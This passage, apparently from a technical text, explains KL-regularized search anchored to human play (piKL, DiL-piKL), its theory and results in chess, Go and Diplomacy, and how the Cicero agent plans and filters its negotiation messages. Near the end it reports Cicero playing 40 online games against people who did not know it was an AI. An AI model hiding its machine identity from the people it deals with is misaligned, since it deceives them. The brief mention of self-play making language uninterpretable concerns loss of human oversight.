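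1. Write out the divergence, so that the objective becomes Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ).
2. Consider moving a little probability from one action to another. At the best policy no such move helps, so a little more probability must be worth the same on every action. On action a it is worth Q(a) − λ · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ.
3. Set this equal to the same constant for every action and solve for the logarithm: ln π(a) = ln τ(a) + Q(a)/λ + constant.
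4. Take the exponential of both sides and scale the results to add up to 1.

The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ )

where ∝ means "in proportion to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula and describes it as the original policy tilted exponentially by reward. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that any other policy falls short of the best possible value by exactly λ times its KL divergence from this one, so no other policy does equally well.

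Suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and search estimates the values of the moves at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The move with the highest estimated value is the one people choose least often.

| Policy | First move | Second move | Third move | Expected reward | KL from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anchor** | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.518 | 0 |
| **λ = 1** | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.518 | 0.0004 |
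| **λ = 0.1** | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.527 | 0.05 |
| **λ = 0.01** | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.598 | 2.79 |

Only the differences in value between moves matter, and only relative to λ. If one move is worth λ more than another, piKL multiplies its odds relative to that move by e, or about 2.7. The third move is worth 0.1 more than the first, so piKL multiplies its odds relative to the first by about 2.7 at λ = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.01.

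The agent chooses among moves of equal value in the same proportions as the anchor. If two ways of arranging a support order in Diplomacy are equally good and people use one of them three times as often, the agent does too. Reward alone would not determine how often it uses each. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a version of this for reinforcement learning. When training under a KL penalty converges, the policy divides its probability among equally rewarded actions in the same proportions as the initial policy did.

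Under this formula, the agent never plays a move that the anchor gives zero probability, however good the move is and however small λ is.

### Two conventions with a human anchor

In a game with several players, the value of a move depends on what the others do, so the formula no longer gives a direct answer. An example is the two-convention game, where two copies of an agent score 1 if they choose the same side of the road.

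Suppose people choose side A 80% of the time. Let x be the probability that each copy chooses A. Choosing A then earns x and choosing B earns 1 − x, so the formula requires

x / (1 − x) = 4 · exp( (2x − 1) / λ )

The 4 is the human odds of 80 to 20, and the exponential is the effect of reward. Because x appears on both sides, the equation can have more than one solution.

At λ = 0.5 there is one solution, with x near 0.96, so the copies make a common human habit almost certain. At λ = 0.2 there are three solutions, near 0.998, 0.25 and 0.04. Copies that start just above 0.25 climb to 0.998, and those that start just below it fall to 0.04. The pair that falls settles on side B, and its members match each other 93% of the time but match a person from this population only 22% of the time.

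The change happens at a λ of about 0.23. Above this threshold, the human convention is the only equilibrium. Below it, the other convention is also an equilibrium, and the starting point determines which one the copies reach, as in the game without an anchor. Copies that start from the human policy, at x = 0.8, reach the human convention at any λ, so a good start can make up for a weak penalty in this game. If people split 60 to 40 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.34, because a smaller human majority needs a stronger penalty to preserve it. With an extremely strong penalty, the copies reproduce the original 80/20 human split and match each other only 68% of the time.

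The starting point matters here because reward favors whichever convention the partner already uses. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, studied small zero-sum games, where this effect is absent. One was Kuhn poker, a three-card game whose equilibria differ in how often a player bets with the worst card, from never to one time in three. All of these equilibria do equally well against the best possible opponent. An agent that started out betting the worst card 5% of the time, with an anchor that bet it 30% of the time, ended at 30%. With the two rates swapped, the agent ended at 5%.

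Leal's anchors in that test were equilibria, but human play seldom is. When he used a fixed anchor that was not an equilibrium, the two players' possible gains from switching to a best response totaled 0.08 to 0.25 points, a large amount in a game whose value is 1/18 of a point. He could eliminate most of these gains by periodically resetting the anchor to the agent's current policy, but then the anchor is no longer a fixed record of human behavior.

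### piKL-hedge, iteration by iteration

In Diplomacy, the value of an order depends on choices that the other players are still making. piKL-hedge handles this by simulating the same turn many times. It extends hedge, an older algorithm that gives more probability to actions that would have done well so far. For one turn of Diplomacy it works as follows:

1. For each player, draw up to 30 likely sets of orders from a network that imitates people. These are the candidates.
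2. Give each player a policy over the candidates, using the formula below.
3. Draw one set of orders for each player from these policies.
4. For each candidate, use a second network to estimate the position that would have resulted if the player had chosen it while the others kept the orders just drawn. Add the result to the candidate's running average.
5. Return to the second step. After 512 iterations, average each player's policies over all of them, and let the agent draw its real orders from its own average.

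Bakhtin and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, write the formula for iteration t as

πᵗ(a) ∝ exp( ( Qᵗ⁻¹(a) + λ · ln τ(a) ) / ( κᵗ⁻¹ + λ ) )

Here Qᵗ⁻¹(a) is the candidate's average value over the earlier iterations, and κ is a temperature that starts high and shrinks toward 0. In the early iterations, when the averages rest on few samples, the high temperature keeps the policies close to uniform. With λ = 0, the formula is ordinary hedge. Once κ is near 0, the formula becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the one-player solution, with each value averaged over the other players' play so far.

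The two-convention game makes this easy to follow by hand. Take λ = 0.2, the 80/20 anchor, and a temperature of 1/t after t iterations. On the first iteration the temperature is infinite, so each copy chooses A with probability 0.5. Suppose both draw A. Side A now has an average value of 1 and side B an average of 0, and the formula gives

( 1 + 0.2 · ln 4 ) / ( 1 + 0.2 ) = 1.06

as the logarithm of the odds for A, or a probability of 74%. If both draw A again, the probability rises to 86%. After ten such rounds it is nearly 99%.

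If both had drawn B on the first iteration, the probability of A would have fallen to 35%, and a second B would have lowered it to 26%. The other convention is also stable at λ = 0.2, so a run of unlucky draws can lead to it. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues scale the temperature to how much a player's results vary and shrink it with the square root of the number of iterations, so early draws have less influence than in this example.

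### What the two theorems guarantee

Jacob and colleagues prove that the average policy stays within a certain distance of the anchor, in games with any number of players and any mixture of cooperation and competition. After T iterations,

KL(π̄ ‖ τ) ≤ (1/λ) · ( R/T + D )

where π̄ is the player's average policy and D is the largest possible difference between two rewards. R is the player's regret, which is how much more she could have earned in total, counting the penalty, by using the best single policy throughout. With a suitable temperature schedule, the regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of T, so R/T goes to 0 and the limit on the distance approaches D/λ.

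A player who follows the anchor incurs no penalty, so leaving it is worthwhile only if the extra reward covers the penalty. The extra reward cannot exceed D, so the penalty, which is λ times the distance from the anchor, cannot exceed D either.

This limit is useful only when λ is large compared with the rewards at stake. In the example with three moves, D is 0.1, so at λ = 0.01 the limit is 10 nats. Even an agent that always chose the third move would be only 3 nats from the anchor, so the limit rules out no policy in this example. In Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, a λ of 0.001 gives a limit of 1,000 nats.

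The other theorem concerns strength, and it covers only two-player zero-sum games. If both players use piKL-hedge, then with probability 1 any pair of policies that their averages settle on is close to an equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty. Neither player could gain more than the larger of the two values of

λ · β, where β = max ln( 1 / τ(a) )

by switching to another policy. The maximum runs over the player's available actions, so β depends on the one that the anchor considers least likely. If that action has probability 0.05, β is 3.0, and with λ = 0.01 neither player could gain more than 0.03. This also follows from the price of leaving the anchor. Switching to any policy costs at most λ · β in penalties, so a player would already have taken any larger gain. If the anchor gives some legal action zero probability, β is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

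Jacob and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide coins among several fields and whoever puts more coins on a field wins it. With ten coins, three fields and an anchor that treats all divisions as equally likely, a larger λ brought the policy closer to the anchor and made it easier to exploit. A uniform anchor gives a quantal response equilibrium, in which players are less likely to make a mistake the more it lowers their payoff. A human anchor adds information about which mistakes people tend to make.

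Bakhtin and colleagues later proved that two-player zero-sum games have a unique equilibrium when the penalty is included, and that the policies themselves converge to it, not only their averages. This result does not extend to cooperative games, because the two-convention game has more than one such equilibrium when λ is below 0.23. No theorem establishes how strong piKL-hedge will be in seven-player Diplomacy.

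### Why ordinary tree search is also anchored

In chess and Go the players take turns, and programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself both games, use Monte Carlo tree search. Each round of the search begins at the current position and follows moves to a position it has not visited before. At every position along the way, it picks the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / ( 1 + n(a) )

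where Q(a) is the move's average result so far, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant. The prior τ(a) is a network's guess at how likely the move is. A network then evaluates the new position, and the search updates the averages along the path. When the rounds run out, the program chooses its real move in proportion to how often the search tried each one.

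The second term is a bonus for moves that the prior favors and the search has seldom tried. Nobody designed it as a KL penalty, but *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the share of tries each move receives approximates the policy with the highest value of

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ_N · KL(τ ‖ π), where λ_N = c · √N / ( |A| + N )

and |A| is the number of legal moves. The argument rewrites the bonus as λ_N · τ(a) divided by the move's current share of the tries, counting one extra try for every move. That is exactly how much the penalty shrinks when the move receives a little more probability. Each round therefore gives its next try to the move that raises the penalized objective fastest.

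At the solution, the total of value and bonus is the same for every move, as *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out. Writing α for this common total gives

π(a) = λ_N · τ(a) / ( α − Q(a) )

If τ comes from a network that imitates people, ordinary tree search already penalizes leaving human play. It differs from piKL-hedge in how the penalty changes during the search and in the order of the two policies in the divergence.

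The penalty in tree search weakens as the search runs longer. With c = 2 and 30 legal moves, λ_N is about 0.18 after 50 tries and 0.03 after 5,000. This works well when the goal is to find the best move and the prior is only a first guess. A researcher who wants human-like play has to keep the search short or raise c. In piKL-hedge, λ stays fixed, so more iterations improve the estimate of the equilibrium without weakening the penalty.

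Reversing the divergence puts the anchor first, which changes how the agent treats moves that people like but that score poorly in search. The table uses the earlier example, in which people choose three moves with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the third move is the best.

| λ | Agent first, as in piKL-hedge | Anchor first, as in tree search |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.69, 0.26, 0.05 | 0.69, 0.26, 0.05 |
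| **0.1** | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.53, 0.31, 0.16 |
| **0.01** | 0.00, 0.03, 0.97 | 0.07, 0.05, 0.88 |

The order hardly matters when the penalty is strong. When it is weak, the agent-first version almost never plays the first move, while the anchor-first version still plays it 7% of the time. As a move's value drops, its probability falls exponentially with the agent first, but only in inverse proportion to the gap in value with the anchor first, because the anchor-first penalty becomes infinite if the agent completely drops a move that people play. Unlike the agent-first penalty, it can also let the agent adopt a move that the anchor rules out, if the move is good enough.

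Jacob and colleagues put the agent's policy first in piKL-hedge's KL divergence because this made the algorithm easier to analyze and program. They say the exact form of the penalty mattered much less for their purposes than having a reasonable one, but they give no figures for this.

### Predicting human moves in chess and Go

For chess, Jacob and colleagues used three Maia networks, each trained on roughly 10 million online games between players of similar rating. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. In both games, they compared the network alone with a 50-round tree search that used the network as its prior.

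Accuracy in the table is the percentage of positions in which the model's first choice matched the human's move. The last two rows give the search's win rate against the network alone, as a percentage, with a draw counting as half a win.

| | Network alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess accuracy, rated 1100** | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
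| **Chess accuracy, rated 1500** | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| **Chess accuracy, rated 1900** | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| **Go accuracy, professionals** | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| **Chess wins, 1900 network** | – | 72.2 | 79.5 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| **Go wins** | – | 73.2 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 96.4 |

A smaller c means a weaker penalty. From left to right, the search wins more games, while its accuracy rises and then falls. At c = 2, it predicts the moves of 1900-rated players and Go professionals more accurately than the network alone, by 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, and beats that network in almost nine games out of ten. The accuracy gains are small but well above the standard errors of about 0.1 points. The search also gave the moves people played a higher average log probability, so it improved the whole distribution and not only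 the first choice.

The gains were larger for stronger players and slower games, which suggests that search captures planning that imitation misses. Search added 0.2 points of accuracy for players rated 1100. For players rated 1900, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, although few games were that slow. Earlier researchers found that search made the Maia networks worse at predicting people, but they used the settings of a standard chess engine, which pull search much less strongly toward the prior.

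Strong engines that learn without human games are poor models of human play. Three versions of KataGo, an open-source Go program, predicted the professionals' moves 35% to 43% of the time. None of the chess or Go agents in the study played against people, so the only evidence that they play like people is how well they predict recorded moves.

Later work found a similar pattern with a better network, Maia-3, which *Chessformer* introduced to predict human moves without search. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor available. Carlson used a chess engine to evaluate Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, then trained a small network on human games to adjust their probabilities. This network learns how much weight to give the engine, whereas piKL sets that weight with λ.

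For online blitz chess players rated above 3000, the adjusted model predicted the move played 66.1% of the time, compared with 60.1% for Maia-3 alone. A version trained without the engine's evaluations gained almost nothing, so the extra training was not the main cause of the improvement. The engine helped most in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely lost to a tactic and the player avoided it. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the improvement was tiny. In Go, adding search improved predictions of professionals' moves but not those of strong amateurs.

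Carlson's results agree with the earlier ones that search helps most with the strongest players. They also suggest that search adds less for weaker players, since a good imitating network may already capture most of what those players calculate. Part of the gain above 3000 may instead come from Maia-3's lower reliability at the highest ratings, which leaves more errors for the engine to correct.

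### Strength and prediction in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues used the same imitating network to propose candidate orders and to serve as the anchor. They measured how well each agent predicted individual orders in 226 human games. They then played one copy of the agent against six copies of the imitating network, and one copy of the imitating network against six copies of the agent. The two rows without a penalty are for agents that search with older methods, one with hedge and the other with regret matching, the equilibrium-finding method behind SearchBot.

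| Search method | Score among six imitators | Imitator's score among six of these |
|---|---|---|
| **piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1** | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| **piKL-hedge, λ = 0.01** | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| **piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001** | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| **piKL-hedge, λ = 0.0001** | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| **piKL-hedge, λ = 0.00001** | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| **Hedge, no penalty** | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| **Regret matching, no penalty** | 46.2% | 1.4% |

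With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitating network, and its score was more than 1.4 times the 14.3% that another imitator would average. But search without a penalty scored more than twice as high, so the most human-like setting was much weaker.

With λ = 0.001, the agent scored about 6 percentage points higher than search without a penalty and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. Each score has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference in strength is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

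Agents trained by self-play predicted people's orders much less accurately. DORA, which learned without human data, matched 29.1% of them. The agent that started from human data matched 37.8%, even with the network that proposes its moves frozen during self-play.

In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve on the imitating network's predictions of human play at any λ. The Diplomacy search looks only one turn ahead and considers a few dozen of the enormous number of possible orders, so it may add less of the planning that people do. In chess and Go, the agent that predicted best also won most of its games against the imitator, while in Diplomacy a λ that keeps the predictions as accurate as the imitator's yields only a modest gain in strength.

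### Why a mild penalty can make an agent stronger

Limiting an agent with a penalty can raise its score in Diplomacy, because the agent has to guess what six other players will do and its estimates of the resulting positions contain errors. If the agent faced a fixed problem and knew the exact value of every action, the penalty could only lower its score.

Because piKL-hedge applies the penalty to every player in the simulation, it also changes the agent's predictions of what the others will do. Suppose people keep a certain army in place 100 times as often as they move it, but the network that evaluates positions gives moving it a value 0.002 higher. With no penalty, the agent would eventually predict the move with certainty and plan its own attack around it. With λ = 0.001, the odds in favor of staying fall only from 100 to 1 to about 14 to 1. If the advantage were 0.02, the agent would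 predict the move with near certainty despite the penalty. A mild anchor therefore favors what people usually do when the values are close, but still lets the agent reject a serious blunder.

The penalty probably also protects the agent from errors in its own evaluations. When search compares 30 sets of orders using noisy estimates, the highest-rated set is more likely than the others to be overrated. An unusual order may also lead to positions that are rare in human games, where a network trained on those games has had fewer examples to learn from. Requiring a larger advantage before the agent makes an unusual choice prevents some of these mistakes.

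The results fit the explanation about guessing other players' moves, though they cannot separate the two effects. In another test, Jacob and colleagues filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, some of which imitated people and some of which searched for an equilibrium. The agent with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for regret matching. This advantage was much smaller than among six imitators, as expected if a human anchor helps mainly by predicting human-like players. In a similar pool, piKL-hedge with λ = 0.1 averaged 15.6%, compared with 36.8% for regret matching.

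These experiments used a single λ both to model the other players and to choose the agent's own moves, but the best value for each was different. A λ of 0.1 modeled people about as well as imitation did, while 0.001 produced the highest score. An agent can expect others to stay near human play while departing from it more freely itself, and Bakhtin and colleagues used separate values for the two purposes when they built the penalty into training.

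## Anchored self-play in Diplomacy, without and with conversation

piKL-hedge plans one turn at a time and relies on a second network to estimate how good each resulting position is. A network that learns those estimates only from human games has little to go on, because each game lasts many turns and produces a single final result. Self-play can supply far more games, but it also pulls the agent away from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore applied the KL penalty during self-play as well.

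### Starting from human play is not enough

Deep Nash value iteration (DNVI) takes a simpler approach and starts self-play with networks that already imitate people. DORA uses nearly the same training loop but starts from random networks. In both, a policy network learns to propose the orders that the search chose, and a value network learns to predict the resulting scores.

Human games influence DNVI only through its starting networks. Bakhtin and colleagues tracked DNVI and DORA through training. They measured each agent's score among six copies of HedgeBot, which searches without a penalty using networks trained on human games. They also measured how often the policy network's most likely order matched the human's in about 630 games held out of training. Both agents moved away from human play as training went on, and they ended far behind the anchored agent Diplodocus-High on both measures.

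In the two-convention game, copies that start from an 80/20 human split never leave the human side. Diplomacy probably allows drift because people's habits there are not an equilibrium. Training on reward changes the habits that lose points, and each change alters which orders score best for the other players. The training loop can also make a change permanent. Once the search stops using a human order, the policy network proposes it less often, and the search cannot return to it after it drops out of the candidates. This would explain why freezing the policy network in its human-trained state helped the earlier human-started agent.

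### Player types in DiL-piKL

With a single λ, piKL applies the same penalty to every player for departing from human habit. Distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL) replaces that λ with a probability distribution over several values. On each iteration, the search draws a λ for each player from the distribution and applies the piKL formula with it. Each λ represents a type of player, from those who mostly play for points at low λ to those who follow human habit at high λ.

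In the earlier army example, people keep the army in place 100 times as often as they move it, and the agent estimates how much more a move would be worth. The table shows the effect on the predicted probability of a move, first for two fixed values of λ and then for an equal mixture of the values 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

| Advantage of moving | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 | Mixture of four types |
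|---|---|---|---|
| **0.002** | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| **0.02** | 7% | 100% | 52% |
| **0.2** | 100% | 100% | 77% |

With a fixed λ, the prediction switches from near-certainty that the army will stay to near-certainty that it will move. With the mixture, the prediction changes gradually, so the agent prepares for both possibilities. The mixture also keeps some probability on a player who follows habit even when it leads to a worse move, which is useful when the agent doesn't know the other players.

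The agent uses this distribution to predict the other players, but chooses its own orders with a low λ. During games, Diplodocus assumed each player was equally likely to have any of the four values in the table, and itself played with the lowest, 0.0001. But on the first turn, it used higher values for everyone, including 0.01 for itself, so that its openings would be about as varied as people's.

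At a λ of 0.0001, the penalty hardly restrains the agent's own play. Its conventions stay human mainly because it expects human-like partners, and it does best by following the conventions its partners follow. In the two-convention game, suppose that a share f of players choose side A 80% of the time, as people do, and the rest choose whichever side pays better. If the rest all chose B, a random partner would choose A with probability 0.8f. B would be the better choice only if 0.8f were below 1/2, so a convention of choosing B can survive only when f is below 5/8. It could therefore survive with equal numbers of both types, but players who started from human habits would have no reason to adopt it.

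Several older methods also correspond to particular choices of the two λ values, one for the agent and one for everyone else. If all players have a very high λ, the result is imitation. If all have a λ near zero, the result is ordinary equilibrium search. If the agent has a λ of zero and the others have a very high λ, the agent computes a best response to imitated humans. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent of this last kind, BRBot, for comparison.

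### The training loop

RL-DiL-piKL puts this search inside self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it in these steps:

1. Train a policy network to imitate people and a value network to predict their results, using about 46,000 games from the site webDiplomacy. The policy network learns only from the better-rated half of the players.
2. Save a copy of the policy network as the anchor, and never change it.
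3. Play practice games. On each turn, the current policy network proposes candidates, and DiL-piKL computes each type's policy using the saved anchor.
4. Draw one type's λ at random and play that type's orders.
5. Train the value network on the expected scores and the policy network on the orders of randomly drawn types.
6. Continue practicing with the updated networks.

Here the anchor pulls the search toward human play in every practice game, however much the networks have changed, whereas DNVI's only link to human play weakens with each update. Because the fourth and fifth steps draw types at random, the policy network keeps proposing orders that habit-following players would choose as well as stronger ones. The practice games also include positions that both kinds of play produce.

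The value network learns how a position will turn out if everyone plays fairly well and in a fairly human way. A network that imitated humans would blunder more, which would distort the estimates of positions that hold only with accurate defense. Most of the gain appears to have come from the value network's estimates. When Bakhtin and colleagues ran DiL-piKL with networks trained only on human games, it scored no better among other agents than hedge without a penalty. With networks from the new training loop, the score rose significantly.

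Bakhtin and colleagues prove that each type's regret stays small in games with any number of players. As with piKL-hedge, though, there is no proof that the policies converge in seven-player Diplomacy.

### Diplodocus among other agents

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus-Low with types at λ = 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with types at 0.01 and 0.1. They tested each agent by adding it to a pool of eight others and running 1,000 games, with all seven seats filled at random from the pool. Equally skilled players would average a score of 14.3%, and each score has a standard error of about 1 point.

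| Agent | Human data used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-Low** | Start and fixed anchor | 29% |
| **Diplodocus-High** | Start and fixed anchor | 28% |
| **DNVI, proposals frozen** | Start and frozen policy network | 20% |
| **BRBot** | Imitated partners | 18% |
| **DNVI** | Start only | 15% |
| **HedgeBot** | Imitation only, no self-play | 14% |
| **DORA** | None | 13% |

All seven use the same network design, so the differences come from training and search. DNVI scored barely higher than HedgeBot, which had no self-play training. Freezing DNVI's proposals added 5 points, and the anchor added another 8 or 9.

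The pool probably favored Diplodocus, since five of its eight members used DiL-piKL themselves. Diplodocus expects other players to be a mixture of such types, so it modeled most of the pool correctly.

### Diplodocus among people

In the test, 62 people, from beginners to experts, took part in 200 games. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was a machine but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour so that they had no financial reason to collude.

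The table ranks the agents among the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five games. Elo is a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opponents and the country a player was assigned.

| Agent | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diplodocus-High** | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4 |
| **Diplodocus-Low** | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4 |
| **BRBot** | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4 |
| **DORA** | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3 |

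The person in second place had an Elo of 162 and averaged 25% over 13 games. Two people had higher averages than both versions of Diplodocus, but one played only two games and the other only one.

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High's 4-point lead over BRBot is smaller than the standard error of the difference, nearly 6. Its 14-point lead over DORA is almost three standard errors, so the comparison between anchored and unanchored self-play is much more secure. The contractor that ran the games also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 too early.

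DORA's 13% is close to what an average participant would score. It held its own despite its conventions, as it had against weaker agents, but its skill gave it no advantage among people.

Three expert players also reviewed the games. Each received seven games by each of the four agents, one per country, without knowing which agent had played. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two chose Diplodocus-Low on both questions, while the third chose Diplodocus-High and called Diplodocus-Low very weak. One expert rated Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate as low, and another rated it as very strong. Some of the disagreement may arise because each expert saw different games.

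The experts' comments on the other two agents are more consistent and describe failures of convention. DORA started fights it could not win and seemed to misjudge what people would do. One expert noted that it kept playing as if an attacked neighbor would make the best move instead of taking revenge. BRBot constantly sent signals by ordering supports for several players at once, including supports that invited others to take its own centers. The experts found many of these orders nonsensical.

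Like the negotiating agent of 2017, BRBot trained only with imitated humans, and it may have overfit to them in a similar way. If an imitating network becomes friendlier after almost any support order, the best response is to issue many of them, but people see through this. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that Diplodocus overfits less because its simulated partners are less likely than pure imitators to play badly.

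### How Cicero turns plans into messages

In the full game, players also negotiate in private before each turn, so an agent needs to write and understand English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent that does both. Its strategic part chooses moves, and its language model writes messages that fit them.

The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned general English from internet text. The researchers then trained it to predict almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. For each message, the model received the conversation so far, the position, recent orders and the sender's rating. In play, the researchers set the rating to the highest level so that the model would write like a strong player.

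A model trained this way writes plausible messages, but nothing connects them to a plan. The researchers therefore also gave it an intent as input, which is a set of orders for the sender and the recipient. If the intent has Cicero attacking Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might write a message asking for that support.

Human records contain no intents, so the researchers had to infer them. The orders that players later gave are a poor guide, because a player may lie or change plans after writing. Instead, they trained another network to predict orders from conversations, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. They scored each turn by how likely the next turn's conversation was to include a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". For each message in the data, they cut off the conversation at that point, added a line from each side confirming the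 orders, and had the network predict what both players would do. On a small test set, 97% of the predictions contained the orders that the message described, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

During a game, Cicero produces a message in four steps:

1. The planning search chooses the orders that Cicero currently means to give.
2. For the recipient, Cicero considers orders that the search expects the recipient might give and that people would plausibly discuss in that conversation. It picks the ones that help Cicero most.
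3. The language model writes candidate messages that fit both sets of orders.
4. Filters reject poor candidates, and Cicero sends one that remains.

Expert players rated unfiltered messages from 126 situations. When the model was given intents, 93% of the messages fit the agent's plan, compared with 83% when it was given only the position and the conversation. The share that the experts considered high quality rose from 29% to 37%.

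The largest filter on Cicero's messages is a set of 16 classifiers, which the researchers trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones, such as messages with the wrong country or a miscounted number of armies. In games with people, these classifiers rejected 53% of candidate messages. A second filter uses a network that predicts moves from conversation, and rejects messages that lower the predicted probability of Cicero's planned orders. It removed about 19%. A third filter estimates how each message would change the recipient's orders and how that would affect Cicero's score. Others remove insults, repetitions and claims about things the model has no information about, such as earlier games.

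### Messages as a way to change the anchor

Replies affect Cicero's moves through the piKL anchor, which comes from a network that predicts people's orders from the position and the conversation. Each new message can therefore change the anchor.

In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England, which it is fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, pulls back its own fleet, and starts moving its armies away. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees only if France leaves two of its own provinces, Cicero rejects the condition because it would leave France too exposed.

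In the last case, imitation alone could have failed badly. In one test position, the imitating network gave England a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing. The network then gave the move to Belgium an 85% probability. In human games, people usually thank each other for agreements they have really made, so the network learned that thanks predict compliance. piKL corrects this by also considering whether the move would help England.

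Because the conversations are private, Cicero runs a separate DiL-piKL search with each of the other players, using only their shared conversation. It then chooses the orders with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected score against the predicted orders, τ(a) is the probability of the orders under the conversation-based anchor, and λ is 0.003. The values for the other players range from 0.001 to 0.3 before an adjustment for how uncertain the position is. If two sets of orders are about equally good, Cicero prefers the one that fits what it has said.

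### Reward that does not reach the language

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Cicero's value network by self-play in games without conversation. Simulating conversation would have taken a very large amount of computation, and they note that self-play had made language uninterpretable in earlier research, including the 2017 negotiation study.

Silent practice has a problem of its own, because people in the full game coordinate through messages. Suppose that France and Germany agree in private on a German-supported French attack, choosing the Ruhr half the time and Munich the other half. An anchor for each player separately would have the support match the attack only half the time. The researchers therefore used one anchor for all seven players, which imitates the combinations of orders that people give:

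π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp( Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) / λ )

Here a is a full set of orders for all players, and Qᵢ is the value to player i of that player's own orders. The matching pairs remain likely, even though the practice games contain no messages. The researchers used a simplified version of this method that kept both λ, at 0.03, and the anchor fixed throughout. Against six coordinating imitators, an agent with the resulting value network averaged 55%, compared with 47% when training anchored each player separately. In a pool of agents that did not coordinate, anchoring each player separately did better, scoring 26% compared with 22%.

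The language model was never trained on game results, so it could not drift from English to a code that worked better in practice. It also had no partner learning alongside it, unlike the agents in the cartoon and translation games.

Game results could still influence Cicero's messages in two ways. The search chose the intents, and therefore the plans the messages were about. The third filter chose among finished messages, like the rerankers in the cartoon game. The researchers limited the first influence by considering only intents that people might plausibly discuss, and they rejected richer kinds of control partly because these might push the model toward unusual text. They limited the second by having the filter act only when the best and worst of eight candidates differed noticeably in estimated value. It then removed the worst three instead of picking the best.

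Simulated games supported these limits. The researchers placed one version of Cicero among six agents that imitated people's messages and moves, or among six copies of standard Cicero.

| Version of Cicero | Among six imitators | Among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| **Without intents or filters** | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| **Without nonsense filters** | 35.8% | – |
| **Sending about four times as many messages** | 50.4% | 15.7% |
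| **Sending no messages** | 13.7% | – |

Against imitators, the number of messages mattered far more than their content. In human games, friendly players write to each other often, so the imitators treated frequent messages as a sign of friendship. Removing the nonsense filters did not hurt performance, since it let more messages through. Reinforcement learning with these partners would probably have taught the model to send many messages, whether or not they made sense.

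Cicero's language still changed in some ways, even though reward was kept away from it. Within a conversation, the model imitated its own earlier messages, so one short, dull message made more of them likely, and the researchers had to add a filter to prevent this. They also report that Cicero sometimes contradicted itself or its plans. In one test game as Austria, it objected to an Italian move that it had suggested.

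### Cicero's results with people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It sent 5,277 messages and had an average score of 25.8%. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so equally skilled players would average 14.3%, and the 12.4% average reported for Cicero's opponents follows from Cicero's own score. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, Cicero ranked second, behind a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games.

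The opponents did not know they were playing with an AI. No in-game messages indicated that anyone suspected it, although one player later wondered whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot.

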